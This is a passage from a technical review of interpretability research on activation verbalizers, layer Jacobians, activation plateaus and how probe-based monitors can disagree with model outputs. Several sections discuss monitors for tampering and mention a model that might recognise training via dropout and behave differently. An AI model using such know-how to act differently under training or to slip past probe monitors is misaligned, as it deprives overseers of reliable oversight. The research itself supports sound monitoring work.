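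Li and colleagues began with six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as the currency of a country named in the text. Given Llama activations, LIT answered 64% correctly on average, the same as an ordinary Llama model given the text instead. For Ministral, LIT scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model, which again averaged 64%. Success on these questions therefore shows only that the activations preserve enough of the input to answer them.

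For a harder test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people and asked verbalizers about those people's countries and tastes. When the facts fitted common associations with the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, although it had never seen the biographies. When they shuffled the facts between people and trained a new target model on them, accuracy fell to 3%. LIT's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, which suggests that LIT was relying on the names.

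In another version, the researchers also invented the attributes, so that no model could guess them from general knowledge. The table shows LIT's average accuracy over six attributes.

| Target model trained on the facts | Verbalizer trained on the facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% |
| No | Yes | 27% |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence that the verbalizer fills in facts. The target model had never learned these facts, so the verbalizer could not have read them from its activations. In the tests behind the lower two rows, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

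The top row is weaker evidence against verbalizers, because the verbalizer could succeed there only by producing invented words it had never seen. The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations, since a linear probe trained on the target model averaged only 25% in the middle row's setting.

### Replies and newer evaluations

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own set of 100 fictional people. The verbalizers had not trained on these people, and the prompts contained only the people's names. Accuracy was about 14% on open models, compared with 5% for models without verbalizer training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They also tested models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. Their verbalizer found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the prompt, so recovering the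 input text can't explain this result.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a more controlled comparison across four base models, each with three versions that conceal the words "moon", "ship" and "snow" respectively. In the part of the prompt that was identical for all three versions, 12% to 25% of the descriptions contained the correct secret word, depending on the base model. At most 3% contained another version's word. Since the text was the same, this difference must come from the activations.

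Verbalizers can also bring out information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight activations than when given the text itself. This doesn't prove that the model had already inferred the answers, because a verbalizer might make inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

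Predicting behavior seems harder. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, help predict if an edit to a prompt will change a model's behavior. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone.

Zhao and colleagues' approach raised the best score for Llama activations on questions about details from 0.53 to 0.62. But 37% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive in the version with the best overall score. A correct guess from the prior also scores the same as information read from the activation.

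### Changing the activation but not the prompt

To test whether a verbalizer is reading the activation or filling in from its prior, researchers can keep its prompt fixed and change the activation in a way they understand. If the description changes accordingly, the verbalizer is reading that part of the activation. If it stays the same, the verbalizer may be relying on its prior, or the change may not have affected the information in question. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs that the target model and the verbalizer would answer differently, and checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer. The comparison of secret words uses the same approach.

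Bazzani and Mossing added steering vectors for 58 concepts to activations at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and checked whether the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the concept. Detection improved through most of training, and giving the verbalizer activations from more layers helped. A final round of training, which rewarded claims that the text supported and penalized false ones, made the descriptions more accurate but less sensitive to the added concepts. An added concept doesn't appear in the text, so this reward may have taught the verbalizer to leave it out.

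Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 toward or away from a representation of being tested by adding vectors at every layer, each about 10% as long as a typical activation. In all six evaluations, steering toward the representation increased the number of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned testing, and steering away reduced it. Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but point out that the difference could be artificial wording or formatting rather than a belief about being tested.

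These edits are large and deliberately meaningful. No published work appears to measure how much a description changes under small perturbations, such as the shifts of about 1% that rounding causes. The closest results concern the verbalizer's settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalizer is sensitive to the factor by which they scale activations before inserting them. In their question-answering models, simple rewordings of a question changed scores by about 10%. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes SAE directions in words, also tests robustness to the prompt and the insertion method.

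A direct measurement would have to allow for randomness, because verbalizers usually sample their words and can describe the same activation differently each time. Researchers could generate 20 descriptions of an activation and 20 more after perturbing it by 1%, then compare how often each claim appears. They would also need to test a change that should alter the description, because a decoder that ignored the activation and relied on its prior would pass the first test.

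## Measurements of how trained models stretch and compress perturbations

How much a 1% shift in an activation affects later layers depends on the shift's direction, because each layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. For a trained model, researchers can compute these stretch factors instead of bounding them. They have found condition numbers of up to about a million for a single layer. Condition numbers vary between layers mostly because of directions that shrink almost to nothing, and this shrinkage matters more for inversion than for probes.

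### The Jacobian of one layer

The Jacobian of a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 by 4,096 entries, each the derivative of one output number with respect to one input number. Automatic differentiation, which also computes gradients during training, gives these derivatives exactly, up to rounding. The Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches or compresses very small perturbations.

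Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is

J = I + R,

where I is the identity matrix and R is the Jacobian of what the layer adds. If R were zero, every singular value would be 1. For a direction to shrink to almost nothing, the layer has to add a change that nearly cancels the original one. For example, if the input moves by 1 and the layer's contribution moves by −0.999 in the same direction, only 0.001 is left.

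### Directions that normalization removes

LayerNorm, a standard component of transformers, subtracts the mean of an activation's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. Its output therefore stays the same if we add the same amount to every entry or multiply all the deviations from the mean by the same positive factor. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) point out in *ReZero is All You Need* that LayerNorm's Jacobian therefore has two singular values of zero for each token.

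Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, give the full Jacobian. If y is the activation minus its mean, d is the number of entries, g is a vector of learned scale factors and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, it equals

diag(g) / √(‖y‖² + c) × (I − yyᵀ/(‖y‖² + c) − 11ᵀ/d),

where 1 is the vector of all ones. The last term removes a uniform shift exactly. The term before it removes a change of scale completely only if c is zero, and otherwise leaves a tiny fraction, c/(‖y‖² + c). Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and so removes only changes in the activation's overall length.

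The original transformer normalized the residual stream itself, so every layer lost these directions. Bachlechner and colleagues found that untrained 64-layer transformers of this type had many singular values that were zero to machine precision, while those of shallow ones clustered around 1. Most current models normalize only a copy of the stream, which they feed to the attention or feed-forward step. A change in length stays in the stream, where it can affect a linear probe even though it can't affect the next attention step.

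### Condition numbers in trained models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They ran the models on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and differentiated each layer at the last token's activation. The condition numbers in the table are typical values across the samples.

| Layers of Llama 3.1 8B | Condition number | Overlap of leading input and output directions |
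|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | about 10⁶ | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | 10² to 10³ | 0.30 |
| 20–31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 0.56 |

These figures are only orders of magnitude, and an appendix to the same paper gives the range as 84 to 10⁵. The other two models showed similar patterns. In every trained model, the largest singular value was fairly stable across the middle and late layers, while the smallest fell sharply at both ends of the model. The late layers therefore resemble the squashing map more than the stretching map. The middle layers, where developers often place probes, are the best conditioned.

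The last column compares the 64 input directions that produce a layer's strongest responses with the 64 output directions of those responses. An overlap of 1 means that the two sets span the same space, and unrelated directions would give about 0.016. The overlap is low in early layers, so the perturbations that grow most there come out in different directions. It rises in later layers mainly because the layers' own contributions become small relative to the stream. Without the identity matrix, the overlap stays below about 0.20 at every depth.

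Fernando and Guitchounts also stress that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which means the layers rotate directions as well as scaling them. This is weak evidence of an effect of training, because about 99% of the eigenvalues of a random real matrix of this size are also complex.

Another of their measurements helps explain why worst-case bounds are so loose. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an exact bound only if the leading directions of successive layers line up. In Llama, the average overlap between one layer's 64 leading output directions and the next layer's 64 leading input directions was 0.016, which is the chance level. In trained OLMo, the overlap was about twice the chance level.

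### Composing the layers

To follow a perturbation through the model, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers. They summarized the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the product by its effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ².

The effective rank is k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In Llama, it fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers together.

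OLMo's developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training, so the effects of training can be separated from those of the architecture. The effective rank of all layers together fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after 1.41 million steps. This is a factor of about eight, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude. The true factor may be larger, because they kept only the 512 largest singular values in this calculation, which limited the effective rank to 512. The same limit applies to the effective rank of 436 for Llama's last layer. For OLMo's last layer before training, they used all the singular values and obtained 4,006.

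Training also reduced the overlap between input and output directions within individual layers, from 0.95 to 0.65 in OLMo's middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in its late layers. The late layers are therefore nearly symmetric largely because of the architecture, but training produced much of the difference between early and late layers.

Training also changed which numbers a layer responds to most strongly. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped the 4,096 numbers in OLMo's activations by how they vary together, then compared numbers linked to several groups with numbers linked only within their own. Before training, no layer responded significantly more to the first kind. A third of the way through training, 14 of the 32 layers did, and by the end 24 did. The effects were moderate, and 13 of Gemma's 42 layers responded more to the second kind.

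A matrix can have a large range of singular values even when its eigenvalues are all equal. The matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but it sends (0, 1) to (100, 1), and its singular values are about 100 and 0.01. Replacing the 100 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and makes both singular values 1. Fernando and Guitchounts made the corresponding change to every layer's average Jacobian, removing its non-normal part, and multiplied the Jacobians together again.

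| Model | Effective rank as first reported | Recomputed from average Jacobians | Recomputed without the non-normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 7.1 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 5.9 | 39 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 42 | 55.5 | 314 |

In OLMo, this nearly returned the effective rank to its value before training. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size also raised the effective rank, to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The concentration therefore depends on the particular structure that training produces, not just on the size of the entries.

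### What an effective rank of seven means

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude from a low effective rank that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions are preserved through the model. But effective rank weights each direction by its squared singular value, so a low value shows that a few directions dominate the output, not that the others are lost. For example, a map that multiplies seven directions by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged has an effective rank of 7.1, yet it shrinks nothing and its inverse never enlarges an error. Contrary to the paper's suggestion, then, effective rank can't limit how many features the model passes on. As support, the paper cites James Golden's 2025 analysis of Llama 3.2 3B, which found a stable rank of 1 to 3, but stable rank also weights directions by their squared singular values.

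The calculation also leaves out the surrounding text, because Fernando and Guitchounts took each activation from a full passage but put it through a copy of the layer with no other tokens present. Attention weights add up to 1, so a lone token always gives itself a weight of 1, whatever the perturbation. The Jacobians therefore miss the way a perturbation can redirect attention, which is what prevents attention from having a global Lipschitz constant. They also give the token's own contribution its full weight, whereas in real text much of the attention may go to earlier tokens, so the true condition numbers could be higher or lower.

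Derivatives describe only very small changes and may be inaccurate for a perturbation of even 1%. Some experiments with larger perturbations have found plateaus, regions around natural activations in which the outputs of later layers barely change.

Fernando and Guitchounts also don't state whether they composed the Jacobians of individual texts or their averages. The recomputed values in the table suggest averages, since they are close to the original ones for Llama and Gemma, though less so for OLMo. Averaging can lower or raise the effective rank. If one text has the Jacobian diag(1, 1) and another has diag(1, −1), both Jacobians preserve two coordinates, but their average, diag(1, 0), erases the second. The average of diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), which each erase one coordinate, keeps both at half their size. The effective rank of 6.7 may therefore not describe any of the 1,000 texts. Averaging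 doesn't affect the condition numbers of single layers, because they come from individual samples.

### Jacobians in context

The problem of averaging is central to the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce. The lens averages the Jacobian from the activation's layer to the final layer over many texts and later token positions. It then multiplies the activation by this average and converts the result into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary.

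Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive this average. For a perturbation v of length 1, the length of the averaged response is

a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average length of the individual responses. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response's direction is across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across texts (ρ_c). If a perturbation has a large effect in every text but the effects point in unrelated directions, they almost cancel out in the average. In small transformers trained on artificial data, the formula mostly predicted the order in which the lens ranked the features.

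Ostrow and colleagues also computed individual Jacobians for four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They obtained 768 Jacobians per model from 96 passages, which included Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, contracts and recipes. In all four models, the 100 largest singular values of the average Jacobian formed a visibly different pattern from those of the individual Jacobians.

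Unlike Fernando and Guitchounts, they kept the whole passage in place. But their Jacobians describe how perturbing one token in the middle layer changes the next token in the last layer, and a perturbation can reach the next token only through attention. The Jacobians therefore exclude the direct path along the residual stream, which contributes the identity matrix, so their spectra can't be used to correct the condition numbers for Llama.

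### Sensitivity in the forward direction

Numerical analysts also use the term "condition number" for the sensitivity of a function at a particular input. Budzinskiy and colleagues use it in this sense. When they measure changes by length, they call the condition number normwise, and it equals

‖J‖ × ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where ‖J‖ is the largest singular value. It is the greatest factor by which a small relative change in the input can grow in the output. The smallest singular value doesn't appear, since nothing is being inverted.

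The two definitions can give very different values for the same map, as RMSNorm shows. If its learned scale factors are all equal and the small constant is zero, the ratio of its Jacobian's largest to smallest singular value is infinite, because RMSNorm discards changes in the input's length. But its normwise condition number is 1, so it does not enlarge small relative errors.

The componentwise condition number compares relative changes in individual entries. A change of 0.001 in the second entry of (1, 0.001) is 0.1% of the vector's length but 100% of that entry. In language models, a few activation entries can be far larger than the rest, so an error that is small relative to the whole vector can be large relative to the small entries.

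RMSNorm at most doubles the largest relative error in any entry, but LayerNorm can amplify it much more. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1 and the others equal to 1/64. The mean is about 0.0159, so subtracting it from the small entries leaves values very close to zero. A 1% error in the original entries can then become an error of about 130% in the result. This is a special case. If the small entries alternate in sign instead, a 1% error grows to only about 3%.

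Attention adds another source of sensitivity. If two tokens each have a score of 1,000, softmax gives each a weight of one half. Changing the scores by 1%, to 1,010 and 990, shifts almost all the weight to one token. Budzinskiy and colleagues proved that the sensitivity of attention grows at most with the square of the size of its inputs. Their bound doesn't depend on the length of the text, because they measure a perturbation by its largest size at any single token.

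For the whole model, they bound the error after each step by a multiple of the previous error plus the new rounding error. The multiple depends on how fast the residual stream grows. Normalization divides the stream by its length, so an error of length 1 becomes a 10% error in the next step's input if the stream has length 10, but only a 1% error if it has length 100. The bound rises exponentially with depth if the stream doesn't grow, but only polynomially if the stream grows in proportion to depth.

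Budzinskiy and colleagues compared 32-bit and 64-bit calculations in GPT-2 XL on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens. The trained weights were so large that the error bound became "practically vacuous". The absolute error in the trained model grew exponentially, but slowly. In tests under serving conditions, rounding noise increases only slightly with depth relative to the activations, which also grow.

They also multiplied the weights that write to the residual stream by a constant. The relative error mostly kept the same pattern, because the stream and the error grew together. The exception was that the trained model's behavior changed when the constant rose from 2 to 5, which altered how the stream developed.

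### Consequences for inversion, steering and probes

Inverting a layer with a large ratio of singular values can greatly amplify small errors. Suppose a layer stretches perturbations by at most a factor of 10 and has a condition number of 10⁶, so its smallest singular value is 0.00001. If the output has length 10, storing it in bfloat16 introduces an error of about 0.015, or roughly 0.0002 in any one direction. Recovering the input along the weakest direction divides that error by 0.00001, which makes it more than 20. With a condition number of 500, as in the middle layers, the error would be about 0.01.

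Recovering a text is easier than this suggests, because the activations of candidate texts can differ along stronger directions. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts in Llama-3.1-8B was much larger at the last layer than at the first. So the late layers can shrink some directions severely and still keep real texts apart, partly because attention keeps bringing in information from other tokens.

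Steering uses the map in the forward direction, so small singular values mean that steering along the corresponding input directions has little effect, instead of causing large errors. In the example with seven strong directions, a random steering vector of length 1 typically changes the output by about 41, and 99.9% of the squared change lies in seven output directions. Many different steering vectors would have nearly the same first-order effect, even without an exact null space. The condition number doesn't determine whether a particular vector v has a strong effect, which depends on ‖Jv‖, or whether the effect is the one the researcher wants.

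For a probe, it matters on which side of the layer it sits. If it takes the layer's input, what the layer does next has no bearing on its score. If it takes the output, a small perturbation δ of the input changes the score by

w·(Jδ) = (Jᵀw)·δ.

The relevant quantity is the vector Jᵀw, whose length lies between the smallest and largest singular values of J, each multiplied by ‖w‖. A single backward pass through the layer computes it without forming the full Jacobian J. If the layer shrinks the direction that separates the two classes, noise added after the layer becomes more harmful, but earlier noise does not, because the layer shrinks it equally in that direction.

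The singular values of later layers also can't be used to tell which properties a probe can detect. Ostrow and colleagues proved that the directions with the strongest average effect on later layers may account for almost none or almost all of the variation in activations. A probe can therefore work well with a direction along which activations vary widely between texts, even if steering along that direction would have very little effect.

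## Experiments that perturb activations directly

A Jacobian describes only infinitesimal changes to an activation. To measure the effect of larger changes, such as 10% or half of the activation's length, researchers change the activation by a chosen amount and run the rest of the model. The output often barely changes until the edit is large, and then it shifts abruptly. This tolerance comes from the layers after the edit, so it doesn't protect a probe that takes the edited activation as its input.

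### Moving one activation

In the basic experiment, researchers run the model normally on a short text and store the activation at one early layer, usually at the last token. They then replace that activation with a changed version and run the remaining layers. They can compare the two runs by the distance between their activations at a late layer, or by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities have shifted.

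Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. To keep the length fixed, many experiments rotate the activation instead. Rotating a by an angle α towards a unit vector u that is perpendicular to it gives

cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u.

Rotating an activation by an angle α moves it by 2 sin(α/2) times its length. Rounding typically moves an activation by 1% of its length, as much as a rotation of about 0.6° would. A rotation of 40° moves it by 68% of its length.

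### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations from the first layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions. The KL divergence from the original output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They call this flat region around a natural activation an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, the output began to change immediately.

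Plateaus were shorter when the rotation pointed towards the activation of another text than when it pointed in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this comparison, because follow-up work suggested that the choice of random directions might explain much of the difference. Directions drawn uniformly at random had far less effect than random directions drawn to match the covariance of natural activations.

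Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations in a straight line from one text's activation to another's. One pair of texts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". For such pairs, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed close to its value for the first text, jumped partway along the line, and then stayed close to its value for the second. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output barely changes stable regions.

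When the two texts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar texts probably share a region. But they plotted each change as a fraction of the total, so a straight line shows that the change was evenly spread but not whether it was small.

The experiments also used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while untrained models showed almost none. Results were similar for several other model families but not for Gemma. However, later rotation experiments did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

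### How later layers counteract a change

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced plateaus through the layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them, so how pronounced they were depended mostly on the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement. When the researchers moved the activation while holding the outputs of the feed-forward layers fixed, the plateaus disappeared completely. Fixing the outputs of the attention layers instead had little effect.

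In many models, a layer also partly undoes what the previous layer added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the contributions of neighboring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity between neighbors was about −0.2. If two contributions are equally long, the second removes 20% of the first. The effect appeared during pretraining and was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

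To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, and the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer cancelled some of the main directions in a contribution almost entirely and reinforced others by about half. Such cancellation is one way a layer can shrink a direction almost to nothing, an effect seen in the Jacobian measurements.

This mechanism can't be necessary for plateaus. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and both families have plateaus or stable regions.

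### One direction or a mixture of two

A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that models represent more features than an activation has dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. In theory, a model that computes with such features must suppress this interference while letting genuine features through. A change along one feature direction should therefore have more effect than a change of the same size spread over several.

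Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the response at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. Their candidate features included contrastive directions, which are differences between mean activations for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair of directions, they found the plateau-breaking angle along each direction alone and along various mixtures. This is the angle at which the response reaches half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

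Take a mixture that just breaks the plateau, and let c₁ and c₂ be its components along the two directions. Measure each component in units of the size that breaks the plateau on its own. The researchers fitted the equation

c₁ᵖ + c₂ᵖ = 1,

which describes a circle for p = 2 and bulges towards a square as p grows. In an equal mixture, both components are 2^(−1/p), so the whole perturbation has length √2 × 2^(−1/p). For p = 2 this is 1, which means that only the overall size of the perturbation matters. For p = 2.3 it is 1.05, so the mixture has to be 5% larger than a perturbation along either direction alone. As p goes to infinity, it approaches 1.41. Each direction then has its own threshold, and the plateau breaks only when one component reaches it.

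The last column of the table applies this formula to the median exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra size needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| Frequently active SAE directions | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| Directions optimized for a large response | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
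| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

The effect is small but consistent. If each of two contrastive directions breaks the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture breaks it at about 31.5°. The average exponent for contrastive directions stayed above 2 in all six models and under changes of layer, threshold and response measure. The experiments covered only pairs, but if the same formula held for more directions, the effect would grow. An equal mixture of 100 directions would have to be 35% larger than a perturbation along one of them to break the plateau.

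A linear map would usually produce an exponent of 2. If the later layers acted as a single matrix J, the squared response to a perturbation v would be ‖Jv‖², and the edge of the plateau would be an ellipse. Such an ellipse can resemble a curve with a slightly higher exponent if the two directions have partly opposite effects. A cosine similarity of −0.09 between the effects would move the edge 5% farther out for an equal mixture of the two directions. This could explain the results only if the effects of contrastive directions oppose each other more than those of the control directions do. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this explanation. If it is correct, the effects would then reinforce each other and the fitted exponent would fall below 2.

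The exponents for true features may be higher than those in the table. In a small artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, the exponents were 2.3 to 2.6. But a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with high exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

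### Natural and synthetic activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, extended the rotation experiment to full circles. They took a circle centered at the origin that passes through an activation, and ran all the points on it through one or more layers. They call this a spherical probe, although it is not a classifier. At each angle they recorded how much the layers changed the vector's length and how fast the output moved as the angle changed.

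Around natural activations, the layers increased the length moderately, with much stronger growth in the regions on either side. The researchers also sampled synthetic activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. At many layers, the length grew less for these, or even shrank, so a simple threshold on growth could separate the two kinds. The threshold's AUROC, the chance that a random natural activation scores higher than a random synthetic one, reached a maximum of 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B.

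These figures come from the best layer in each model. At other layers, the growth test's AUROC was often between 0.8 and 0.95, but it fell to 0.62 at layer 4 of Qwen and to chance at Qwen's last layer, so the test is informative only at some depths.

The speed measurements resemble the earlier findings about plateaus. Along a circle through two natural activations, the output of a block of several layers changed slowly near each activation and quickly between them. Pairs of synthetic activations mostly lacked this barrier of fast change. On a new sample of pairs, the height of the barrier separated natural from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984.

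Finlayson and colleagues conclude that natural activations lie in attracting basins, and they interpret steering as moving an activation from one basin to another. In dynamical systems, an attracting basin is a set of starting points that all end up in the same place. The speed measurements support only a weaker claim, that distances grow less near natural activations than elsewhere. The growth of synthetic activations became more like that of natural ones over successive layers, which is better evidence of attraction.

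Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built synthetic activations from SAE directions in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. How closely these behaved like natural activations in a sensitivity test depended on which directions were combined and in what proportions. But the synthetic activations didn't have plateaus like those around natural ones. Experiments that use such activations may therefore overestimate how sensitive the model is to small errors in ordinary use.

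### How plateaus coexist with large condition numbers

A large condition number doesn't imply that the layer amplifies any perturbation, so a layer can have a condition number of a million while the model tolerates a rotation of 40°. In the Jacobian measurements for Llama, the condition numbers varied mainly because some directions shrank almost to nothing, and this shrinking also creates a plateau.

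Like the squashing map, a plateau is stable in the forward direction but hard to invert. Suppose the later layers compute tanh(10(x − 1)), an S-shaped curve that rises steeply from −1 to 1 around x = 1, and natural activations lie at x = 0 and x = 2. Moving from 0 to 0.5 changes the output by only about 0.0001, so output noise of that size hides the difference when recovering x.

The same function shows why a derivative can be misleading for larger moves. Moving from x = 0 to 1.5 changes the output by almost 2, even though the slope at 0 is only about 0.0000001, because the move crosses the steep section, where the slope reaches 10. Shinkle and Heimersheim found this pattern in GPT-2 Large, where the Jacobians of the feed-forward layers were small on the plateaus and much larger at the boundaries.

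The direction of the perturbation matters too. Measured by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones. A long plateau in random directions therefore doesn't guarantee a long plateau in the worst direction.

### When a probe and the model disagree

A perturbation can change a probe's score even if later layers remove it before it affects the output. For example, suppose a 4,096-dimensional activation has length 100 and lies 5 units from the probe's boundary. A rotation of 10°, well within the plateaus found in GPT-2 Small for random directions, moves it about 17 units. A move straight towards the boundary would change the probe's classification, perhaps with no visible change in the output. If the direction is random, the component towards the boundary is typically only about 0.3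 units, so the classification stays the same.

Conversely, a perturbation perpendicular to the probe's weight vector leaves the probe's score unchanged but may move the activation off its plateau and change the model's output.

How often a monitor's output disagrees with the model's response probably depends on how the probe was trained. A difference-of-means probe uses a contrastive direction, and models tend to be sensitive to such directions. An unregularized probe may rely on directions with very little variance, and later layers may hardly respond to those. None of these perturbation experiments recorded the monitor's output together with the model's response, so the frequency of disagreement is unknown.

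Moving the probe to a later layer gives the model more layers in which to correct earlier errors. But rounding adds new errors at every layer, and the most recent ones are still uncorrected when the probe reads the activation. A late probe may also miss information that the model has learned to remove.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add features for several interpretations of the input, and later layers remove those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the one for millions. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis directly. If it is right, a single-layer probe could detect an interpretation that the model doesn't go on to use, even without an external perturbation.

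In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector for a concept, such as origami, to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on one sentence. Over the following layers, the activations became more similar to those of an unedited run, and the component along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially. This doesn't prove that the change disappeared, because layers can also rotate it into other directions.

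Information about the edit had already spread to later tokens. When asked which of ten sentences contained the added concept, the model was right up to 88% of the time for edits in early layers, compared with 10% by chance. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in the layer just after the edit shifted its attention most strongly towards the correct sentence. An edit can therefore fade at its original position after attention has passed on information about it, and a probe there could miss the edit even though it still affects the answer.

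*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) studied typing errors and similar corruptions in math problems. The layers whose activations changed most were not the layers where restoring the original activations best recovered the correct answer. In the models with the clearest results, the size of the change and the amount of recovery were negatively correlated across layers. A large change at a probe's layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer caused the model's answer to change.

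### Models that report noise in their own activations

If later layers erased every perturbation that leaves a model's answers intact, the model couldn't report such a perturbation. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters could report perturbations. They perturbed the activations for one of two sentences at every layer and asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. The perturbations were either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest.

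When the perturbation was strong enough, every model chose the right sentence about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. Each model had a range of strengths that affected its choices but still let it answer at least 95% of simple questions about the sentences correctly. Perturbing only the first third of the layers made the choices slightly more accurate, so the remaining layers hadn't erased the evidence.

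Asking a model whether any perturbation occurred is a less reliable test. Hahami and colleagues found that adding a concept vector made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This shift fully explained the model's apparent ability to detect the added vector. Fornasiere and colleagues used similar control questions and found that such a bias couldn't explain their results. Most of the models they tested answered yes more often as the perturbation grew stronger, but three, including Llama 3.1 8B, did less well.

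Some training methods use dropout, so Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model might learn to recognize when it is in training and behave differently. They also expect a simple probe could easily distinguish dropout from Gaussian noise. Together with the differences between natural and synthetic activations, this suggests that a monitor could check for direct tampering with a model's internal state. This check may be much less useful against someone who can change only the prompt, because the resulting activations come from an ordinary run of the model.

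## Experiments on steering with different directions

Many changes to an activation barely affect a model's output, so two quite different steering vectors might produce the same behavior. If so, finding the direction for a behavior is an inverse problem without a unique solution. In experiments, quite different vectors can work about equally well on average, but the tests used to support the strongest claim, that they are fully interchangeable, can't establish it.

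### From contrasting prompts to a vector

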